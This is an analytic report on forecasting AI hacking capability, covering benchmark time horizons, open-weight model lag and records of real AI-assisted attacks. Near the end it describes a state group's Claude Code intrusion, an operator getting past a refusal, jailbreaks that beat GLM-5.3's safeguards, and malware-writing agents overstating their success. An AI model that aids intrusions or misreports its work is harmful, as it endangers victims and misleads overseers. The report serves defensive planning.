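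The studies agree much less about how long the horizons are. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on six-minute tasks. Less than a year later, Lyptus put that task length at about three hours. At Peters' doubling rate, that much progress would have taken about two years, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measured horizons. In a later note, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters listed single-shot testing among the limitations of his earlier work.

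Peters's human times may also have been too short. For one of his benchmarks, Cybench, he used the time of the first team to solve each problem in a hacking competition. In a discussion of the study, he agreed that these times are shorter than a typical expert's, and said they could help explain why his horizons were so much lower than METR's. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, describe a cryptography problem from another competition that GPT-5 solved in 35 minutes. The fastest team took 25 minutes, and the median time was 5 hours 52 minutes. The clock started when the organisers published the problem, so the median includes time that teams spent on other things. The problem counts as a 25-minute task if a researcher uses the fastest time and a nearly six-hour task if they use the median, a difference of almost four doublings.

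If a study underestimates every human completion time by the same factor, it underestimates every horizon by that factor too, and the doubling time doesn't change. Defenders can therefore trust the growth rates more than statements such as "models can now do three-hour attacks".

One problem with the growth rates is the token limit. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the firm's recent doubling rate, an increase of that size takes about ten months. AISI writes that extra tokens rarely changed results until recently, because many models got stuck early. If newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, a fixed limit understates the growth rate as well as the horizon. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

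Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, the growth from 16 minutes to 27 in the example above needs very little improvement, and the next few doublings need much more. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show where the scale is uneven.

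AISI's own suite has almost no tasks hard enough to measure the limits of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI could see that both models were well above the trend but not how far, so it did not replace the 4.7-month figure with one that included them. Leaving out any one of the earlier models changes that figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests the figure is reliable for the period before Mythos Preview, but it can't show whether the trend has changed since. METR has had the same difficulty measuring software capabilities. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds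 that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. The leading models at that point scored around 80%, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so the prediction was about seven points too high, which is good for a forecast made a year ahead. A few months later, Mythos Preview scored 93%.

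Pimpale and colleagues also covered Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from hacking competitions. Forecasters at the time had much less evidence for Cybench. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a score of 10% in early 2024, and most models were still below 25% late that year. By November 2025 the best score was 82%.

By a rough calculation, the earlier trend would have led to a score far below 82%. If the score rose from 10% to 25% over the last ten months of 2024, which is generous for most models of the time, another 11 months at the same pace would bring it to about 42%. An S-shaped curve is more realistic, because test scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Extending the trend in the odds of success instead of the score produces such a curve and gives about 53%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that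 their method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer and might be too conservative. The same warning applies to any trend line drawn through the scores of 2024.

Memorised answers might explain some of the rise, since Cybench's problems are public, but they can't explain all of it. On the hardest of Irregular's private tasks, success stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes this increase partly to better software around the models, so it doesn't measure the models alone. Reworr and colleagues also entered GPT-5 against human teams in one of the hardest competitions of 2025, where the problems were previously unpublished, and it came 25th out of 368.

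Ajeya Cotra's forecast for METR's software tasks went out of date faster than any of these. In mid-January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than about 15. By 5 March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely an improvement on the previous model, to 66 hours, far beyond what Cotra had expected for December. The test was so close to its limit that even Cotra could not easily tell how wrong her forecast was.

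GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI had expected the network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result may somewhat overstate its ability. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

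The SWE-bench forecast was slightly too high, while Cotra's forecast and AISI's expectation were too low. These are only three cases, and people may be more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly. Still, defenders who plan from a trend line should allow more room for capabilities to arrive early than late.

### Should the 2026 models have been a surprise?

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, argued in the group's written testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that AI's new cyber abilities continued a long trend, and that anyone caught off guard should treat that as a wake-up call. His evidence was the SWE-bench forecast and a series of flaws that AI systems had found in real software: one in a widely used database during a government-sponsored contest in 2024, 15 zero-days found by university researchers in spring 2025, and about 20 reported by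 Google that summer.

Epoch AI reached a different conclusion the same month. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A defender who relied on the line would have expected a model that scored as high as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but Anthropic announced it in April.

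Epoch AI has the better evidence on exploit writing because its index consists mostly of tests of that skill, whereas SWE-bench measures how well models repair ordinary software bugs. A model can follow the trend on one and exceed it on the other. Meserole's series of discoveries doesn't form a proper trend line because different teams searched different programs with different budgets.

Meserole may well be right about finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at this, and that part of the surge in discoveries after April came from the money Anthropic and its partners spent on searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw.

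A security team that followed these trends in 2025 would have correctly expected a large number of newly found flaws and patches in 2026, but it would have underestimated how quickly a model could turn those patches into attacks. That speed matters more than the number of flaws for setting patching deadlines.

Some of the disagreement came from confusion over versions. Epoch AI notes that several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5. The model also continued to improve after its announcement. AISI tested a newer version that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier version never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. A trend line that plots each model once, on its release date, misses such improvements.

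### What extrapolation adds to testing

A test can't give warning before the model it runs on exists, but a trend line can give notice a year or more ahead, which leaves time for slow work such as replacing old systems. A trend line can also show progress before a hard test does. A defender who watched only Irregular's hardest tasks would have seen almost no progress until mid-2025. But success on the easy and medium tasks was rising steadily for much of that time, and a time horizon takes account of tasks of every length.

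Its main weakness is that it misses jumps. The hospital in the earlier example had 9.4 months at the faster rate. If the next model arrived 7 months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did, the hospital would have 2.4 months. At 13 months ahead, the top of Epoch AI's interval, it would already be too late. AISI's Zero Energy results showed a similar jump, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called a "major step change" in the title of a blog post.

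It makes sense for defenders to start slow projects based on a trend line, but to wait for a test result before paying for temporary measures such as extra night staff.

A trend line also covers only one success rate and token budget, while most defenders want to know more than that. The Last Ones, for example, is a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, it will reach 20 hours in early 2028. Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026. The trend line describes 80% success with 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million. An attacker who can pay for more computing and tolerate failures will therefore have a capability much earlier than the trend line suggests.

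Models may also reach a given capability later in real conditions than benchmark trends predict. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. The gap could be smaller in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked, while a researcher may take weeks to learn that an idea was bad. But AISI states that its trend doesn't show how models would perform against defended systems.

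Turning scores into expected harm requires estimating how many attackers would use an ability, how often they would succeed and what each success would cost the victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) tries this for nine types of attack scenario. Its figures come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise, and partly from language models that simulate experts to make the method cheaper. The results are tentative and, unlike the time horizon, rest on judgment rather than measurement. But they cover the expected harm that a security team has to budget for, which a doubling time alone leaves out.

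## How soon freely downloadable models catch up

Time horizons track the most capable AI models, which are usually closed. Attackers who can't use a closed model have to wait for an open-weight model of equal ability. The lag is the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those who can use the best closed models have roughly that long to act before the same ability may be available without the same safeguards.

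Defenders want to know their lead time, which ends when attackers can use the ability. The lag before open-weight models catch up is a convenient proxy because release dates are public and anyone can test these models, whereas criminals don't announce when they have learned to use one.

### How to measure a lag

Testers run an open-weight model and a series of closed models on the same tasks. They then find the first closed model that did as well and compare release dates:

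lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with an equal score

For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was about four months.

Models are harder to compare when they were tested on different tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, combines results using an approach based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. This approach uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves the task half the time, a model 200 points higher would solve it about 76% of the time, and one 400 points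 higher about 91%.

Some published lags measure how long an open-weight model took to catch up, while others measure how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The second kind grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Those two OpenAI models came out 6 to 7 months before October, but 4 to 5 months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. For a defender estimating how long the next catch-up will take, 4 to 5 months is the better figure.

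Testers can't measure a lag until it is over. If no open-weight model has yet matched a particular closed model, that gap doesn't count towards the average, however long it has lasted. Published averages therefore tend to be too short, especially soon after the best closed models have improved a lot.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight were meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

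GLM-5.2 did less well on AISI's cyber ranges, which require a long sequence of steps. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI based its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on these results. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The 4-to-7-month lag is for the best open-weight model on each kind of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when new. DeepSeek V4 Pro's longer lag matters little to defenders, because an attacker can choose the best model available.

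CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber abilities about equal to those of Opus 4.6, using different tests on the centre's own servers. Its overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind in general. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus Research study, gives a similar lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

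In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI assessed together. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, according to NIST, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. It was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so on 20 flaws on average.

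The joint assessment did not convert these results into months, but a rough conversion is possible:

- **Average progress:** Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind.
- **First complete attack:** Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in results from April, so Kimi K3 was about three months behind.
- **Full exploits:** Kimi K3 had not caught up at all with what Mythos Preview could do in April.

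Irregular found a similar pattern with its own tests. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one in the firm's tests, but that the model solved none of the firm's open-ended research tasks on real targets.

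### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and delayed publishing its weights by two weeks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the company's own figures comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
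| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two testers may have used different set-ups. In September, after running their own tests, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result a little more cautiously, as near Mythos Preview's level.

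Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model because of this danger, so it had some stake in the conclusion. But Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 independently supports it. Pogorelec also reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December AISI reported that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag of openly available models had "broadly held", while their abilities had increased.

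*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. In the Doing Life range, every machine runs antivirus software and the attacker must complete 23 steps, starting inside the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. In a harder version, the attacker starts outside the network with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that version once in 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the range with no planted route, in 12 attempts. These are too few attempts to rule out a noticeable difference between the models.

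The table compares the main estimates, counted from release to release.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
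| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March to April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4.5 months |

Open-weight models are not consistently further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general benchmarks, about six weeks less than its lag on AISI's cyber ranges. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in other skills. Raschka also puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so a defender who followed only American open-weight models would overestimate their time to prepare by almost three months.

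### What each attempt costs

An attacker with a limited budget may prefer a slightly weaker model that costs much less. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that an attempt on The Last Ones using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

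Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that always gets stuck at the same step will get no further in 71 attempts than in one.

Faisal reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Both are still small compared with what a criminal could demand from a company.

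Open-weight models are free to download, but the largest are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most attackers would have to rent servers or pay a company that already hosts the model. A hosting company could watch for misuse, though Ament and colleagues encountered no refusals with GLM-5.3.

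### Why tests of the same model disagree

The estimated lag depends partly on which skill a test measures. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, which puts it about two months behind, but at developing exploits it was closer to Mythos Preview, about four months behind. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 also both score about 84% on CyberGym, which is too close to the maximum for the test to show much of a lag. For a defender worried about how quickly attackers will turn new patches into exploits, the four-month figure is more relevant.

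Partial credit can also hide an important difference between models. An ExploitBench score is the share of milestones a model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but it produced no full exploits.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 32-step attack about 72% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete it only 38% of the time. This may explain why GLM-5.2 looked better on AISI's short tasks than on its ranges. It also fits Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which places the model close to Opus 4.6 overall but found that it completed none of the multi-stage attacks. However, AISI gives its range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck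 because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The estimates are also coarse. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a model whose ability lies between them may be counted as either four or seven months behind. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. Much of the difference between AISI's two figures could therefore come from a single obstacle.

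Finally, a small lag is more trustworthy when an independent tester measures it using private tasks. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2's ability to carry out tasks on its own as rivalling that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which would have put it no more than about two months behind. CAISI found it well below both on ExploitBench, at 21.4% against 38.1% and 40.7%. Contamination may also raise open-weight models' scores on public tests. On the public SWE-bench Verified, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%, but on CAISI's own unpublished software test, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%.

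There is also a bias in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who depends on one model has good reason to make that effort.

### When open-weight models matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding AISI's two estimates to that date gives two possible periods for an open-weight model to match it:

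- A lag of 4 to 7 months gives 7 August to 7 November 2026.
- A lag of 6 to 10 months gives 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027.

The shorter lag was the better guide. GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and the model was already close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. It was still slightly behind on Epoch AI's index, where it scored 160 in October and Mythos Preview 165. According to Kimi's announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due by 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview. It matched the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so it had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at attacking networks by then. AISI did not test whether it could write exploits equally well.

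A team that planned around the longer lag would have expected to be safe until October. It would have been at least a month late for exploits written from public patches, but roughly on time for attacks on whole networks. The earliest date matters most for planning, and it may apply to only one skill.

The estimate also came late. AISI published its first public analysis of the lag in July, only weeks before the start of the shorter period. In April, a defender would have had to rely on general estimates such as Epoch AI's three months, or on the 5.7 months for GLM-5.

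### Why the next lag could be different

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only to closed models from before those jumps.

If open-weight models had continued along the earlier trend, even AISI's longer estimate would have been too short. Epoch AI's trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's level only around November 2026, and open-weight models following it 4 to 7 months later would have reached that level between March and June 2027.

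GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived much sooner because open-weight models also improved suddenly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to additional training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Axios reports that the training included cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in NIST's evaluation, and about two months later GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also a version of Kimi K3 with much more training of this kind. Evidently, a developer can close a large gap without spending the time and money to build a new base model.

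A weak result may therefore give defenders false comfort. In late July, defenders could read that Kimi K3, then the newest open-weight model, had produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 might be so far behind because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, restricting access to the best closed models could slow other developers by leaving them fewer answers to copy. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than a month after the Kimi K3 assessment, so any such protection did not last long.

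A jump also makes the lag less informative. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rose from 157 in March to 165 in April. An open-weight model scoring 158 and one scoring 164 would both fall between those scores, so their lags would be almost the same, even though the second model is much closer to Mythos Preview. After a jump, defenders should look at scores for particular skills as well as the lag.

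The next test of the estimate is Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was already on Epoch AI's index in October, solved it in every completed attempt, but Kimi K3.1 Pro never did. If open-weight models catch up 4 to 7 months after October, one should be able to do the same between February and May 2027. Faisal reports that AISI expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models during 2027. Catching up could take longer if GPT-6 Astra's success depends on something harder to copy than additional training.

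### Attackers who do not have to wait

The lag matters only for attackers who need an open-weight model. Some can already use closed ones, by tricking the safeguards or hiding what they are doing. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign whose operators had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work. Those operators did not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Better safeguards make this harder. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time did not work on Claude, but a determined group would also try more advanced ones.

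Defenders' lead time can also end before any weights are public if a closed model has weak safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service for at least part of October, before the weights came out, and it refused none of AISI's tasks. Moonshot could have cut off a customer who misused the model during that time, but only if it had noticed and chosen to act.

Theft would end the lead time even sooner. An intruder who copied a closed model's parameters could run it privately from that day, perhaps before the developer had announced it, and outsiders might not know. A government could also build a powerful model for its own intelligence service and never release it. Such a model would not appear in any comparison of release dates, so defenders can infer little from a long lag between closed and downloadable models about what a well-funded state can do.

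Unreleased models at ordinary companies can also shorten the warning defenders get. Developers have their models before the public hears about them, so the best public model may not be the best that exists. If a developer announces a new ability three months after first measuring it, rivals may have spent those three months developing the same ability. Defenders would then get three months less warning than the time rivals take to catch up.

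Defenders gain some time because attackers who get a model still have to set up software around it, choose victims and learn how to avoid detection. In Ament and colleagues' Firefox work, the preparation cost far more than each attack. But experienced criminals may adapt quickly. A critic of open releases, interviewed in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, and a group that has never used AI in an attack may need longer than a week.

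A defender can combine these delays separately for each kind of attacker:

lead time = time until the attacker has the model + time to build an attack − time until defenders receive the warning

Suppose a criminal group gets an open-weight equivalent five months after a closed model first reaches the new level, and needs another month to build an attack. If defenders are warned one month after the closed model reaches that level, they have five months to prepare. If a more skilled group gets past the closed model's safeguards in the first week and also needs a month to build an attack, defenders have only about a week. A regional retailer that mostly attracts ordinary criminals could reasonably plan around five months. A defence contractor should assume it has almost no time, and protect its most sensitive systems before the next model is announced.

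## What records of real attacks show

An attacker who can get a capable model may still have no use for it. Defenders therefore have to look at records of real attacks to learn whether attackers use the abilities that tests measure. AI developers and security firms hold most of these records. The records describe AI agents that ran most of a spying campaign and others that turned new patches into attacks. But they also show that most attackers use AI for simpler jobs and that old methods still work well for them.

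### Where the evidence comes from

AI developers' usage logs are the most detailed source, because a developer can read exactly what an attacker asked a model to do. But the logs don't cover open-weight models that attackers run privately. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that each developer's logs also show only part of an attack if the attacker splits the work among several providers.

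After an attack, investigators work from malware, system logs and other traces, which rarely prove that anyone used AI. Investigators can also misread what they find. In August 2025 the security firm ESET discovered PromptLock, which appeared to be the first AI-powered ransomware but was most likely an academic experiment, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026).

In May 2026, another security firm, Sophos, found unusually clear proof of an attacker using AI to write malware. The attacker had left a development system on a device in a customer's network, where about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against security products from Sophos and CrowdStrike. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, doing weeks of work in days. They reported almost complete success in their notes, which the evidence did not fully support. The same operator still went on to steal data and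 deploy ransomware. Sophos found no sign of AI in the finished malware, so an investigator who saw only a victim's computer would probably not have known that AI helped to write it.

Security firms also collect telemetry, which is automatic data about activity on their customers' computers. Sophos collects it from more than 625,000 organisations. Telemetry is useful for counting attacks and working out when they happened, but it usually records what a program did rather than who or what wrote it. Sophos therefore thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security firm can prove.

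Criminal forums show what attackers buy and believe. Sophos found people there selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and a known recruiter looking for someone to write AI prompts. Other users dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. But skilled groups rarely discuss their methods in these forums, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

Official records undercount attacks that use AI. The US Department of Justice has found that victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If attackers used AI in 1,000 attacks, victims reported 15% of them, and investigators recognised the AI in a third of those, official records would show only 50. The companies that hold better records choose what to publish, and many of them sell security products. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that evidence of AI use in real attacks had increased, but they relied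 on analyses by AI companies.

AI also makes it harder to identify the attacker. Investigators often recognise a group by its coding habits, language mistakes and working hours. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can hide all three. Defenders may then learn that someone has a new ability but not whether that someone is a criminal gang or a government, which they need to know to estimate their lead time.

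### What banned users asked Claude to do

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses the company's logs of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. The paper summarises what each account had done and matches it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

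| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for an attack, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another.

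The percentages don't describe attackers in general, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had enough detail to classify. A skilled group that hid its purpose would be missing. The study period also ended just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the data cover only what attackers did with an earlier generation of models.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They explain that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

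Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from better detection. The mix of techniques changed much less than the scores did. Searching for accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and developing malware and other tools became 12% less common, while the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. This is some evidence that attackers were starting to use AI later in their attacks, but it is weaker than the jump from 33% to 56% makes it seem.

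### Attacks run by AI agents

The highest-scoring account in the study belonged to a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets and broke into government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. In one intrusion, the attack went as follows:

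1. The operators chose the objective and connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools.
2. Claude scanned the target's internet-facing services and exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the internal cloud network.
3. It collected passwords and access keys there and used them to move to other systems.
4. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records, and a human directed the final download.

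The group used 30 catalogued techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for instructions.

This campaign happened before tests would have predicted it. No model finished AISI's simulated company network until April 2026. The spies didn't need a model that could do everything alone, because they could make the difficult decisions themselves and move on when an attack on one target failed. A defender who assumed they were safe because models failed a test of autonomous attack would have been at least five months too late.

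Between 2025 and 2026, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code initially refused to help with scouting, but CSIS reports that the operator got past the refusal and began a live attack within 40 minutes. CSIS stresses that the operator directed every stage, and it regards autonomous attacks as largely an aspiration. Sophos likewise called the 2025 spying campaign an anomaly rather than part of a trend.

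More cases appeared in the second half of 2026. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The spies in 2025 built their own agent software, but this case shows that attackers can start from free software instead. It does not prove that the attackers used an open-weight model, because open-source agent software can also run on closed models.

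One popular tool, ARTEX, was intended for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack it and find its weaknesses. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the tool was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. Some panels may belong to legitimate testers, and one user can appear at several addresses, so the number of attackers can't be worked out from this figure.

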